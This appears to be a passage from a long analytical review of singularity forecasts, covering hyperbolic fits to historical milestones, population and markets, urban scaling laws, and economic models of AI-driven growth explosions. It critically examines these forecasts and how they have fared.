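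In 2005 the journal that had published this work asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalls that he had avoided "a whole cult" of believers because they sounded unscientific. He adds that the BBC's *Horizon* programme had found his own publications "too speculative".

In a 2021 update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis checked his earlier forecasts. He found none of the milestones that the exponential version had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. Counted from the last milestone in 1995, the predicted gaps are 13, 7 and 3 years, so the series would have reached its limit around 2021. The logistic version put the next milestone around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

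This is the closest thing to an out-of-sample test in the milestone literature, and the series of constantly shrinking gaps failed it. Kurzweil's equations for computing power are less affected, because they do not forecast milestones. One weakness of the test is that Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) adds AI as a milestone comparable in importance to the internet, at least eight years earlier than the logistic forecast. Modis (2026) nevertheless finds that the milestones from fire to AI fit the bell-shaped rate of growth of a logistic curve, and that complexity may now be at its peak.

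### Choice of events, memory and the log-log chart

Korotayev admits that he had serious doubts about both lists, including how their compilers chose, described and dated the events. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, but few of them match. Modis combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik into one milestone dated to 1950. Splitting it up would considerably shorten the last gaps between milestones.

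To answer the charge that he had picked events to suit his theory, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different scientists and reference works, all of which showed the same acceleration. This is a good answer, and Panov's list is an even better one because it draws on a largely separate scientific literature. But the fifteen compilers could still share a bias, since they were all looking back from about the same time, and people remember and record recent events in much more detail than remote ones.

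The Modis list shows how this could produce the curve. Every tenfold span of time, from ten billion years ago to a hundred years ago, contains between two and four of its events. Spacing events this way, intentionally or not, makes each gap roughly proportional to the event's distance from the present. The rate of events is then proportional to 1/(present − t), a hyperbola whose singularity falls at about the time of writing, so a list compiled in 1500 with the same spacing would have put the singularity near 1500.

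Cutting the Modis list short gives a rough idea of how the forecasts based on it would have changed. The limits below are calculated from the average ratio between gaps, with his dates counted back from 2000.

| Last milestone included | Date | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 560 | 1403 |
| Printing press, New World, scientific method | 1461 | 2270 |
| Industrial and political revolutions | 1775 | 2050 |
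| Modern physics, radio, cars and aircraft | 1900 | 2008 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 1993 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 2035 |

In every row, the limit follows the last milestone by 85% to 90% of the gap between the last two milestones. The billions of years of earlier history fix the ratio at a little over 2, and given that ratio, the date depends almost entirely on the last two milestones.

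The very high R² is weak evidence for Korotayev's curve. The gaps between milestones range from 45 years to six billion, so a curve can miss individual gaps badly and still have an R² of almost 1. For example, the list has 1.6 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, but Korotayev's curve gives 1.1 million.

Korotayev also cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between successive revolutions, close to the factor by which the gaps between them shrank. He takes this as a sign of a deep connection between the two. But if population follows a hyperbola towards 2027, and the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of the time left until that date, the two factors must be equal. They would match even if the spacing came entirely from the habits of whoever compiled the list of events.

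The acceleration may still be real, since farming, writing and steam power followed one another faster than the early stages of life did. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against the curve. Taken literally, Korotayev's fit to the Modis list puts further milestones near 2012, 2020 and 2024. A defender could nominate deep learning, the Covid vaccines and chatbots, and a critic could reject all three, because nobody had set a rule for admitting new events.

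### What happens when events come one at a time

In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Alessandro Bellina and two colleagues give the hyperbola a mechanism. They assume that new things arise from combinations of existing ones. M things can form 2^M combinations, counting the empty one. If larger combinations are harder to realise, so that a combination of i things has weight α^i (with α now a number between 0 and 1), the total is (1 + α)^M. The number of milestones then grows as

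dM/dt = νe^(βM), with β = ln(1 + α)

where ν sets the time scale. Differentiating once more shows that the rate of milestones, ρ = dM/dt, obeys dρ/dt = βρ². This is the growth equation with p = 2, so Korotayev's hyperbola follows.

Bellina and colleagues fitted this model to both lists and obtained dates unlike the earlier ones.

| List | Analysis | Critical time |
|---|---|---|
| Modis | Korotayev | 2029 |
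| Modis | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov | Panov's geometric series | 2004 |
| Panov | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov | *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* | 2016 ± 3 |

The figure of 2058 is probably about twenty years too late, because Bellina and colleagues count Modis's "years ago" from 2020, while Modis counted from 2000. Correcting this gives 2038, still nine years after Korotayev's date. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the date depends strongly on where the data end and that a reliable estimate is almost impossible. When they refit the population hyperbola to data up to 2020, its critical time moves to 2084.

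They also argue that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. Real milestones arrive one by one, and a model that advances in fixed steps gives a finite number at every date. This is correct, but fixed steps can delay explosive growth without preventing it. In the earlier example, dX/dt = 0.05X², X starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 20 years. Calculated in yearly steps, X is only about 10 in year 20, but it passes 2,000 in year 25 and two billion in year 27.

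Bellina and colleagues use the discrete model to predict milestones in 2045 and 2065, on either side of 2058, to show that forecasts can continue past the singularity. (Counting from 2000 would make these 2025 and 2045.) However, each step is as long as the current gap rather than a fixed length, so the rule multiplies the rate by 1 + β, or 1.51, every time. The gaps again form a geometric series, which on their dating reaches a limit around 2103. They call the 2065 date speculative and recommend refitting the model as new events occur.

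United States patents are a useful comparison because the patent office records them as it grants them, so nobody has to choose them in hindsight. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents rose very fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since. Their combinatorial model also fits this pattern, because the number of distinct technology codes available to combine grew only linearly until about 1980. Patents vary enormously in importance, so they are a poor substitute for milestones, but the patent record shows no singularity.

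## The singularity as a phase transition in society, since 1997

Bellina and colleagues treated the infinity in their hyperbola as an artefact of continuous time. Several physicists and systems theorists agree that nothing real becomes infinite, but they take the date at which the curve would reach infinity as a sign of a change in how society is organised. A phase transition in a magnet involves a control parameter, an order parameter and a critical value. Some of the social models include all three, while others include none.

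### Turchin's metasystem transition and Heylighen's global brain

In 1977 the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin used the term "metasystem transition" for the emergence of a higher level of organisation. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen gives the example of single cells joining to form multicellular organisms, and expects a similar transition in society. People, their technology and most of the surrounding ecosystems would form a "global superorganism", with a more intelligent internet as its brain.

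The mechanism is a shared medium in which people build on one another's work without meeting. A typical Wikipedia article has a few dozen editors, most of whom never communicate directly, and each responds only to the text the others left. A better medium speeds up innovation, and some innovations improve the medium. Heylighen borrows Korotayev's equations for population and technology to show that such a loop can produce hyperbolic growth.

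Those equations stopped describing population in the 1960s. Heylighen explains the slowdown in population growth with a distinction from biology. Natural selection favours fast reproduction and short lives when life is risky (r-selection), and fewer offspring with more investment in each when life is safer (K-selection). On this reading, the feedback between people and technology continued, but growth moved from the number of people to their "human potential", meaning their health, education, wealth and IQ.

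In Korotayev's technology equation, T' = cNT, this amounts to replacing N with hN, where h is the potential of each person. If N is constant, technology grows faster than exponentially only while h keeps rising. If h rises in proportion to T^q, for any positive q, then T' is proportional to T^(1+q) and the equation again has a singularity. Heylighen concedes that human potential is hard to quantify and suggests looking at productivity instead. That would make his claim testable, but he does not estimate q or fit the equation to a productivity series.

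His main numerical example is the speed of long-distance messages. He estimates about 0.03 bits per second for couriers on horseback, 3 for the telegraph, 300 for the first computer links of the 1960s, and billions for fibre-optic cables. The last step is far steeper than the others, but the hundredfold gain from the telegraph to the first computer links took roughly a century. Four technologies are too few to distinguish a hyperbola from an irregular series of jumps.

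Heylighen also collects four published dates for the singularity, from Vinge, the doomsday equation, Kurzweil, and Johansen and Sornette. He places the event around 2040, give or take a decade or two, but gives the number little weight. The four dates are not fully independent, because two of them come from hyperbolas fitted to much the same population history.

### Johansen and Sornette's power law

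Johansen and Sornette worked out the change of regime in far more mathematical detail. They start from the growth equation and add a constant to its solution. With s = t_c − t for the time remaining,

X = A + B·s^z

If z is negative, X becomes infinite at t_c. If z lies between 0 and 1 and B is negative, X rises to the finite value A, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. The formula has four adjustable constants: A, B, z and t_c.

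Real series wander around any such curve, and Johansen and Sornette thought that some of the wandering was regular. To describe it they made the exponent a complex number, β + iω. Since s^(iω) equals e^(iω ln s), the real part of the new expression is s^β cos(ω ln s). Adding this to the power law gives

X = A + B·s^β + C·s^β cos(ω ln s + φ)

The cosine repeats each time ln s falls by 2π/ω, or each time the remaining time s shrinks by a factor of λ = e^(2π/ω). The best fit for world population had ω = 6.3, so λ is about 2.7. If one crest came 500 years before t_c, the next three would come about 185, 69 and 25 years before it. These cycles are called log-periodic oscillations, and including them brings the number of constants in the formula to seven.

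Physicists had reported similar oscillations in breaking materials and in models of black-hole formation, and Johansen and Sornette had reported them before stock-market crashes. For the longest financial series they used an extended formula from their 1997 work on large crashes, in which the frequency of the oscillations also shifts:

ln X = A + B·s^β/√(1 + (s/τ)^(2β)) · [1 + C cos(ω ln s + (Δω/2β) ln(1 + (s/τ)^(2β)) + φ)]

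Here τ sets the time at which the frequency changes and Δω the size of the change, which makes nine constants.

The data were United Nations estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998, De Long's series for world output, and six stock indices. The Dow Jones series began in 1790, with reconstructed values before 1896, and the S&P series began in 1871. The other four indices covered Latin America, Europe, the world, and Europe, Australia and the Far East combined.

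| Series | Formula | Constants | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Power law, date fixed in advance | 2 | 2040, 2050 and 2060 all acceptable |
| Population | Power law | 4 | 2078 |
| S&P | Power law | 4 | 2067 |
| Dow Jones | Power law | 4 | 2068 |
| Population | With oscillations | 7 | 2056, or 2079 in a second solution |
| Dow Jones | With shifting oscillations | 9 | 2053, with near-ties at 2046 and 2067 |

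Johansen and Sornette's main estimate of the critical time is 2052 ± 10 for both population and the economy. The population range comes from refitting the seven-constant formula after leaving out a few points at either end. This range excludes the dates in the late 2070s given by the second solution and the simpler power law. The agreement with world output adds little support, because they assumed its critical time and De Long had derived much of his early output data from population.

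The agreement with the Dow is also weaker than it looks. The three best fits have errors within 0.3% of one another but give dates up to 21 years apart. Johansen and Sornette preferred 2053 because that fit had the smallest error, by a slight margin, and its other constants were closest to those they had found for the periods before earlier crashes. The two curves also describe different kinds of singularity, since population becomes infinite while the Dow reaches a finite value, e^A, which is about 80 billion points with the printed constants.

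They took logarithms of output and of the indices, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. In the simpler fits, if ln X rises as 1/s, then X rises as e^(1/s). This function is the textbook example of an "essential singularity", the term Ulam used when paraphrasing von Neumann.

### How many constants the data can support

Adding the oscillations to the population curve cut its typical error from 0.111 to 0.030, a large improvement for three more constants. But there were only 18 or 19 population figures. The curve completes about three and a half oscillations between the year 0 and 1998, and only four figures, for the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500, cover the first one and a third. Johansen and Sornette also note that statisticians used regression models to produce the figures for past centuries, so some of the figures' smoothness, and perhaps some of their waviness, may come from those models.

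They count only t_c, β and ω as the key physical constants, because the fit determines A, B and C from these three and φ depends on the unit of time. But all seven parameters can be adjusted to fit the data.

Johansen and Sornette cite an analysis by Nottale, Chaline and Grou as independent support. In that analysis, 14 economic crises, from the Neolithic to 1975, converge on 2080 ± 30. This is compatible with Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052, but the intervals between the crises shrink by a factor of 1.32, while those between the population oscillations shrink by a factor of 2.7. The list of crises also depends on which events are chosen, as do the lists of Modis and Panov.

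Heylighen doubts regular oscillations for a more general reason. Innovations overlap, and some spread much faster than others, as mobile phones did compared with the web, so he expects the result to look almost random. Regular oscillations would make sense if each major innovation started to spread only after the previous one had finished.

The theory does give a good reason for population and technology to share a critical time. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, work through a case in which technology A and labour L obey, with the constants set to 1,

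A' = LA and L' = L·A^(3/4)

Technology grows exponentially if the labour force is fixed, and the labour force grows exponentially if technology is fixed. Dividing the second equation by the first gives dL/dA = A^(−1/4), so in the long run L is about (4/3)A^(3/4). Substituting this back gives L' = ¾L², so the labour force grows hyperbolically. Since each quantity is a power of the other, both must become infinite on the same date. This explains why they would share a date if there is one, but does not show that the world's constants are large enough to produce it.

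### How the fits have held

With the printed constants, the four-constant curve gives about 11.5 billion people in mid-2024 and the seven-constant curve about 13 billion, compared with an actual population of 8.2 billion. The Dow was predicted to reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. It ended 2020 a little above 30,000. Johansen and Sornette had warned that extrapolation becomes unreliable close to the singularity, but these dates are at least 27 years before their t_c.

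Their own check on the population fit already pointed to trouble.

| Population data up to | Fitted critical time | Years still to go |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| Late 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

With thirty more years of data, the predicted date of the singularity moved almost thirty years later. Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 result as a discrepancy, which hides most of this drift. Bellina and colleagues fitted a simpler hyperbola to data up to 2020 and got a critical time of 2084, again 64 years after the data ended. The date has stayed about sixty years ahead of the forecaster, as one would expect when a hyperbola is fitted to growth that is no longer hyperbolic.

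Estimates of the exponent have also varied. Expressed as the growth exponent p, the 1960 paper's estimate was 2.0, and Johansen and Sornette's two population curves imply about 1.5 and 1.7. Hüsler and Sornette estimate about 3 for 1850 to 1965. For 1970 to 2008, they could not distinguish a power law from an exponential and preferred the exponential because it was simpler.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked in 1970, about 80 years before t_c. They attributed the early peak to finite size and friction, which keep a transition from being perfectly sharp and make the curve bend away before it reaches the singularity. Because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, they suggested that humanity had already entered the transition. Magnets do show this kind of rounding, but physicists can calculate the expected amount from the magnet's size, whereas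 Johansen and Sornette took the 80 years from the population record itself. The demographic transition explains the slowdown without a critical time.

They also allow for very different outcomes after the transition, including a severe recession, a smooth change to an ecological economy, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets, followed by another singularity centuries later. Their firmest claim is that the present era will end and that no innovation of the familiar kind can prevent it. Without a measure of what counts as the present era, it is hard to say what evidence in 2062 would show this claim to be wrong.

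Carbon dioxide is a cleaner case because the measurements are good. In 2011 Hüsler and Sornette found that its concentration in the air was most likely still accelerating towards a finite-time singularity, and took this as a sign of a coming "drastic change of regime". *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics*, a 2014 review from Sornette's group at ETH Zurich, put the end of that acceleration in 1990, two decades before the 2011 paper appeared, with a gradual slowing since.

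### Cities that must innovate faster and faster

Another route to a finite-time singularity starts with differences between large and small cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) compared cities within the United States, China and several European countries. They found that many city totals follow a power law, Y = Y₀X^b, where X is now the city's population. For housing and jobs, b is about 1. For petrol stations, roads and cables, it is about 0.8, so larger cities need less of these per person. For wages, output, patents and serious crime, it is mostly between 1.1 and 1.3. American wages had b = 1.12, so people in a city twice as large earn about 9% more each. Walking speed also rises slightly with city size.

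Bettencourt, the physicist Geoffrey West and their colleagues turned this comparison into an equation for growth. Suppose that a city's resources Y have two uses. Maintaining each resident takes R a year, and adding a new one takes E. Then Y₀X^b = RX + EX', and rearranging gives

X' = (Y₀/E)X^b − (R/E)X

For b other than 1, the substitution u = X^(1−b) makes this linear:

u' = (1−b)(Y₀/E − (R/E)u)

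If b is below 1, u settles at Y₀/R, and the population levels off at (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−b)). If b equals 1, the original equation gives exponential growth whenever Y₀ exceeds R. If b is above 1, the outcome depends on the starting size. A city smaller than (R/Y₀)^(1/(b−1)) cannot cover its maintenance and shrinks. For a larger city u falls to zero, so the population becomes infinite at

t_c = −(E/((b−1)R)) · ln(1 − (R/Y₀)X₀^(1−b))

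Bettencourt and colleagues do not expect this to happen, because resources run out first. They conclude that a city can avoid stagnation or collapse only if major innovations come ever faster.

The intervals between major innovations shrink because population growth is hyperbolic. Suppose maintenance is small, b is 1.15, and each major innovation provides enough resources for a tenfold increase in population. The time needed for each tenfold increase is then the previous time divided by 10^0.15, or about 1.41. If the first takes 100 years, the next three take about 71, 50 and 35 years, and an infinite number would take about 340 years in total.

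This assumes that the innovations leave Y₀ and E unchanged. If each one also cut the ratio Y₀/E by a factor of 1.41, the intervals would stay at 100 years. An innovation that raised the cost of adding a person, for instance by lengthening education, would have this effect.

Bettencourt and colleagues themselves report that housing costs increase with city size roughly as fast as average wealth, which suggests that E does rise. If the costs of maintaining and adding a person both grow in proportion to X^(b−1), the equation becomes Y₀X^b = RX^b + EX^(b−1)X'. This simplifies to X' = ((Y₀ − R)/E)X, which is exponential growth with no singularity, even though b is above 1.

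### Later challenges to the exponents

The city model depends on b being above 1, but for several quantities, whether it is depends on where researchers draw the city's boundary. Bettencourt and colleagues defined cities as labour markets, which include commuter suburbs. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) built cities from small statistical units under many different rules, and most indicators were linear under all of them. In France, b for the same quantity can be above 1 under one official definition of a city and below 1 under another, according to *Paradoxical Interpretations of Urban Scaling Laws* (2015). A later review, *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024), describes a similar reversal in whether small or large cities are greener.

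A separate, statistical difficulty is that a power law has one more constant than a straight line, so it always fits at least as well. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) replaced the usual fit with explicit models of the random variation between cities, and found that the estimate of b is sensitive to the choice of model. *The statistical physics of Cities* (2019) reports that in several of 15 datasets the rigorous test could not reject b = 1, although the simple fit had given a nonlinear result. On these grounds, *Tomography of scaling* (2019) prefers the linear law for many indicators, since it is simpler and does not change with the city boundary.

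Superlinear scaling is more robust for American incomes. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) finds that their exponent stays above 1 whatever the minimum city size, though it is only 1.04 to 1.06.

The growth equation also assumes that a small city will come to resemble today's large cities as it grows. Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, tested this on the wages of 1.12 million Swedish men in 73 labour markets from 1990 to 2012. Comparing cities with one another in 2012 gave an exponent of 1.039 for total wages. Following each city through time, with controls for economic growth, education, experience and migration, gave 1.094. This implies that doubling a city's population raises the average wage by about 7%, not the 9.4% given in the paper. Total wages therefore rose faster than population, and by more than the comparison between cities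 predicts. The pattern was not robust in places with fewer than 75,000 people.

If maintenance is negligible, b equals the growth exponent p, so the singularity date depends on b in the same way. The table shows how long a city now growing at 2% a year would take to reach the singularity.

| Exponent | Value of b | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, US cities (Bettencourt and colleagues) | 1.27 | 185 |
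| Wages, US cities (Bettencourt and colleagues) | 1.12 | 417 |
| Wages within Swedish cities over time (Keuschnigg) | 1.094 | 532 |
| Wages across Swedish cities (Keuschnigg) | 1.039 | 1,282 |
| Linear scaling | 1 | never |

At a given current growth rate, a city that uses a larger share of its resources for maintenance reaches the singularity sooner. With b = 1.15 and current growth of 2%, a city takes 333 years if it needs no maintenance and 134 years if four-fifths of its resources go to maintenance. Predicting a date from this model therefore requires measuring how a city divides its resources, as well as b.

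Two recent papers extend the urban singularity to the whole planet. In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, Wong and Bartlett apply superlinear scaling to civilisations in general. They argue that a civilisation that kept accelerating would burn out unless it gave up unlimited growth for a stable state, and suggest this may be why astronomers have found no other civilisations. In *SAVE 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) connect the urban singularity with AI and climate change in a single "singularity crisis", and propose a worldwide forecasting platform in response. They consider it plausible but not established that the AI and urban singularities will occur in the same historical period. Both papers rely on the result that b exceeds 1, so the doubts about that result apply to them too.

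### Inventions made from earlier inventions

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, ask when combining old inventions leads to a singularity. If N inventions exist and any two can combine with equal probability, the number of pairs grows as N², so

N' = μN²

where μ is the rate at which pairs combine. This is again the growth equation with p = 2.

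Solé, Amor and Valverde fitted a general power law to United States patents after 1980 and found an exponent of about 2.1 and a critical time of 2027. On that curve, the total number of patents should have risen more than sixfold between 2010 and 2025. Bellina and colleagues, using a longer stretch of the same record, found roughly exponential growth since about 1860. Solé, Amor and Valverde also found an exponent near 1 for the industrial revolution and about ½ for the period that followed. They admit that choosing which part of the series to use is hard, since changes in patent-office policy caused some of its jumps.

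The general model is more useful than the date. Suppose that each invention combines k earlier ones, and that an invention becomes less useful as newer ones accumulate. If n inventions have appeared since, its weight is n^(−γ), where γ is between 0 and 1. The total weight of everything available is the integral of n^(−γ) from 0 to N, which is N^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Each of the k ingredients contributes this factor, so

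N' = (μ/(1−γ)^k) · N^(k(1−γ))

The growth exponent is k(1−γ), and a singularity occurs when k is greater than 1/(1−γ). If old inventions never lose their usefulness (γ = 0), combining them in pairs (k = 2) is enough to produce a singularity. With γ = ½, pairs give only exponential growth, and a singularity requires combining more than two inventions on average.

The singularity disappears if inventions become obsolete exponentially, with weight e^(−γn). The total weight is then (1 − e^(−γN))/γ, which cannot exceed 1/γ. Once N is large, inventors in effect draw on a stock of fixed size, and new inventions appear at a constant rate. With γ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, one of the authors' values, that stock is half a million inventions. While N is much smaller than this, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola with a critical time, but growth later becomes linear. A good hyperbolic fit to the early part would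 therefore not show which kind of ageing applies, although the age of the patents that new patents cite might.

### Which models describe a transition

| Model | Control parameter | Critical value | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | Perhaps how well people are connected | None given | Integration into a global brain, with no measure |
| Johansen and Sornette | Time | t_c, from the fit | None given |
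| Bettencourt and colleagues | Exponent b | 1 | Whether growth has a limit |
| Solé and colleagues | Number of ingredients k | 1/(1−γ) | Whether N becomes infinite |

Johansen and Sornette use the term "control parameter" for α, a constant with a critical value of 0, when they derive their nine-constant formula. But α only describes how the curve behaves as t_c approaches. It does not change over time, and nobody could measure it in society separately from the curve.

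The models of cities and inventions are properly specified, and they separate growth that leads to a singularity from growth that does not. But they treat b, k and γ as constants, so a society cannot move from one kind of growth to the other. To forecast a transition, one would have to show that one of these quantities is moving towards its critical value. The transition would come before the singularity, since growth would change character when k passed 1/(1−γ) and the infinity would follow at a later date that depends on N and μ. In the patent record the exponent rose from about ½ to about 2, which would be such a transition if the fits are right. But the earlier period included two world wars and the Great Depression, so outside events may have kept the exponent low.

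### Early warning signs

Many systems recover from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a transition. The magnet shows why. In the simplest theory, a small alignment m above the critical temperature T* decays as

dm/dt = −(1 − T*/T)m

so its recovery time is T/(T − T*), measured in units of the time a single atom takes to respond. At 10% above T* the recovery time is 11 units, at 1% above it is 101, and at T* itself the magnet does not recover at all.

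Slow recovery increases both the correlation between successive measurements and their variance. Suppose random shocks of equal average size arrive every year, and a fraction f of each year's deviation remains the year after. Successive deviations then have a correlation of f, and their variance is 1/(1 − f²) times that of the shocks. If f rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance becomes almost eight times as large. In a society, one might look for recessions that take longer to wear off, or for birth rates and prices that take longer to return to their usual levels after each disturbance.

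None of these signs would be conclusive. A large enough shock can push a system into a new state without warning, and recovery can slow for reasons unrelated to a transition. An accelerating trend also makes successive values resemble one another, so researchers would have to remove the trend first, and the result would depend on how they removed it.

Slower recovery is a sign that a stable state is losing its stability, but the hyperbolic models have no stable state to return to. Suppose p = 2, X is due to reach infinity in 100 years, and a disaster removes a tenth of X. The critical time is then 11 years later, and X never catches up with its old path. When the undisturbed curve has ten years to go, X is less than half of what it would have been. Evidence of slower recovery would therefore support a phase transition like the magnet's, but not any of the fitted dates.

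Johansen and Sornette looked for log-periodic oscillations as a precursor and did not measure recovery times. After removing the trend from the population series, they found these oscillations in seven of their eight versions of the data. Hüsler and Sornette mention that researchers have used related signatures as advance warnings in finance, engineering, climate and ecology, but they do not test population or carbon dioxide for slower recovery either.

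Johansen and Sornette observe that the gap between the Dow and their curve narrows towards the year 2000. They consider this natural, because near a singularity the growth of the index should swamp any random noise. But this runs against the usual warning sign, since fluctuations in a system like the magnet should grow as the transition approaches. The narrowing may also come from the data, because the series before 1896 is a reconstruction.

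## Economists test for acceleration, since 2015

Economists asked which entries in the national accounts should change if machines were about to speed up growth, whereas the physicists and systems theorists had looked for a coming transition in the shape of a curve. The best-known attempt to answer this is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus (2017) is a revision of a 2015 paper, and the final version dates from 2021. He treats the singularity as a boundary in the progress of computing and AI, beyond which economic growth rises sharply and keeps rising.

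### Two routes to acceleration

Nordhaus mainly asks how easily information can replace other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one good becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. They then spend a larger share of their money on the good that got cheaper if σ is above 1, and a smaller share if σ is below 1.

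On the demand side, suppose that software and other information goods get steadily cheaper for households. If σ is above 1, households spend a growing share of their income on these goods, and the whole economy eventually improves as fast as the information sector. If σ is below 1, that share shrinks, and overall growth falls towards the pace of the slowest sectors. The second case is the "cost disease" that the economist William Baumol described.

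On the supply side, the buyers are firms choosing between machines and workers. Let θ be capital's share of income, and let effective capital be the quantity of machines multiplied by their quality. If the number of workers is constant, output grows at θ times the growth rate of effective capital, and the ratio θ/(1−θ) grows at (σ−1)/σ times the growth rate of effective capital. In the table, θ starts at one-third and effective capital grows 10% every year.

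| Elasticity σ | Capital share after 50 and 100 years | Output growth after 50 and 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13%, 4% | 1.3%, 0.4% |
| 1 | 33%, 33% | 3.3%, 3.3% |
| 1.25 | 58%, 79% | 5.8%, 7.9% |

Nordhaus's typical simulation uses σ = 1.25 and lets the quality of capital improve by 10% a year. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. Because a richer economy buys more machines, growth also passes 10%, which the table does not allow.

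### Nordhaus's tests and his dates

The model makes six predictions about which way measurable quantities should move. Robin Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that the best estimates had the wrong sign for four of them. Productivity growth should speed up as the singularity approaches, but it was slowing, according to a summary of the tests in *Are we approaching the singularity?*. Capital should also grow faster than output, and it was not doing so.

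Capital's share of income and the share of information equipment and software in the capital stock moved in the predicted direction, but slowly. Nordhaus extrapolated both trends and concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100. For example, a capital share of 40% that rose by half a percentage point a year would take 100 years to reach 90%. It would take about 125 years if it started at that speed and followed the model's S-shaped path.

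These tests are strong evidence against a singularity that grows out of the kind of automation the economy already had, but weaker evidence against one that starts with a new kind of machine. The extrapolations assume that σ keeps its historical value, which reflects what existing machines can do. A machine that could take over whole jobs would raise σ, and data from before its invention would not show that increase.

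### Two kinds of growth explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over tasks from people. They distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output remains finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell and Korinek adopt this distinction in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

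A Type I explosion needs full automation of production and steady technical progress. If machines do all the work, output is Y = AK, where K is capital and A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then

Y'/Y = g + sA − δ

where g is the growth rate of A. With A constant, g is zero and growth is merely exponential. With A rising by 2% a year, the growth rate climbs too. Take s = 20%, δ = 5% and A = 0.3 at the start. Output then grows by 3% a year at first, by 13% after fifty years and by 41% after a hundred.

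A Type II explosion also needs machines to help produce the technology. Hold the number of people fixed and write

K' ∝ AK^α and A' ∝ K^β A^φ

where α and β measure how strongly capital contributes to production and to research, and φ is the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. For capital to grow at a steady rate, it has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. For technology to grow at a steady rate, it has to grow β/(1−φ) times as fast as capital. When the product of these two factors is above 1, no steady rate satisfies both, each quantity keeps pushing the other to grow faster, and both become infinite on the same date. With α and φ below 1, the condition is therefore

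β > (1−α)(1−φ)

Neither activity has to be fully automated, but the condition can be hard to meet. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reports that estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for the United States between 1930 and 2015 correspond to a φ of about −2.1, which means new ideas have become much harder to find.

| Capital's exponent in production, α | Effect of existing knowledge, φ | β must exceed |
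|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 0 | 0.67 |
| ⅓ | −1 | 1.33 |
| ⅓ | −2.1 | 2.07 |
| 0.8 | −2.1 | 0.62 |

A β above 1 means that doubling the machines more than doubles research output, which few economists would assume. With today's α of about one-third, Bloom's estimate therefore rules out a Type II explosion in this model, but with α at 0.8 it does not. Automating ordinary production can matter as much as automating research, because it determines how much new capital each discovery leads to.

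Trammell and Korinek also find models in which AI raises the growth rate once and permanently, and others in which it lowers it. Growth theory alone therefore rules out very little, and the predictions come from the values an economist assigns to the exponents and elasticities.

### Tasks that resist automation

The equations for a Type II explosion assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between machines and people, so a shortage of people never holds output down for long. Aghion and his coauthors think this assumption may fail because growth can depend on tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

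Suppose every product needs two groups of tasks. At the start, tasks that machines can take over account for 80% of the cost, and tasks that only people can do account for the other 20%. Let the elasticity of substitution between the groups be ½. If machines make the first group x times as productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by 1/(0.8/x + 0.2).

| Productivity in the automated tasks | Output | Share of spending on the human tasks |
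|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 96% |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 100% |

The first tenfold improvement more than triples output. The next raises it by about a third, and all later ones together raise it by another 4%. Farming is the standard historical example, since enormous gains in output per farmer left food a small part of rich countries' spending.

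The example leaves out the workers whom automation frees for other tasks. If people did all the tasks at the start, automation frees 80% of them to do the remaining fifth of the work. Five times as many people then do the human tasks, and the ceiling on output rises from 5 to 25 times the starting level. An economy that made this transition in twenty years would grow by an average of 17% a year. At 30% a year, the transition would take about twelve years. Such a bottleneck limits how far growth can go but allows a very fast, temporary boom, so it is a good argument against infinite output but a weaker one against an upheaval.

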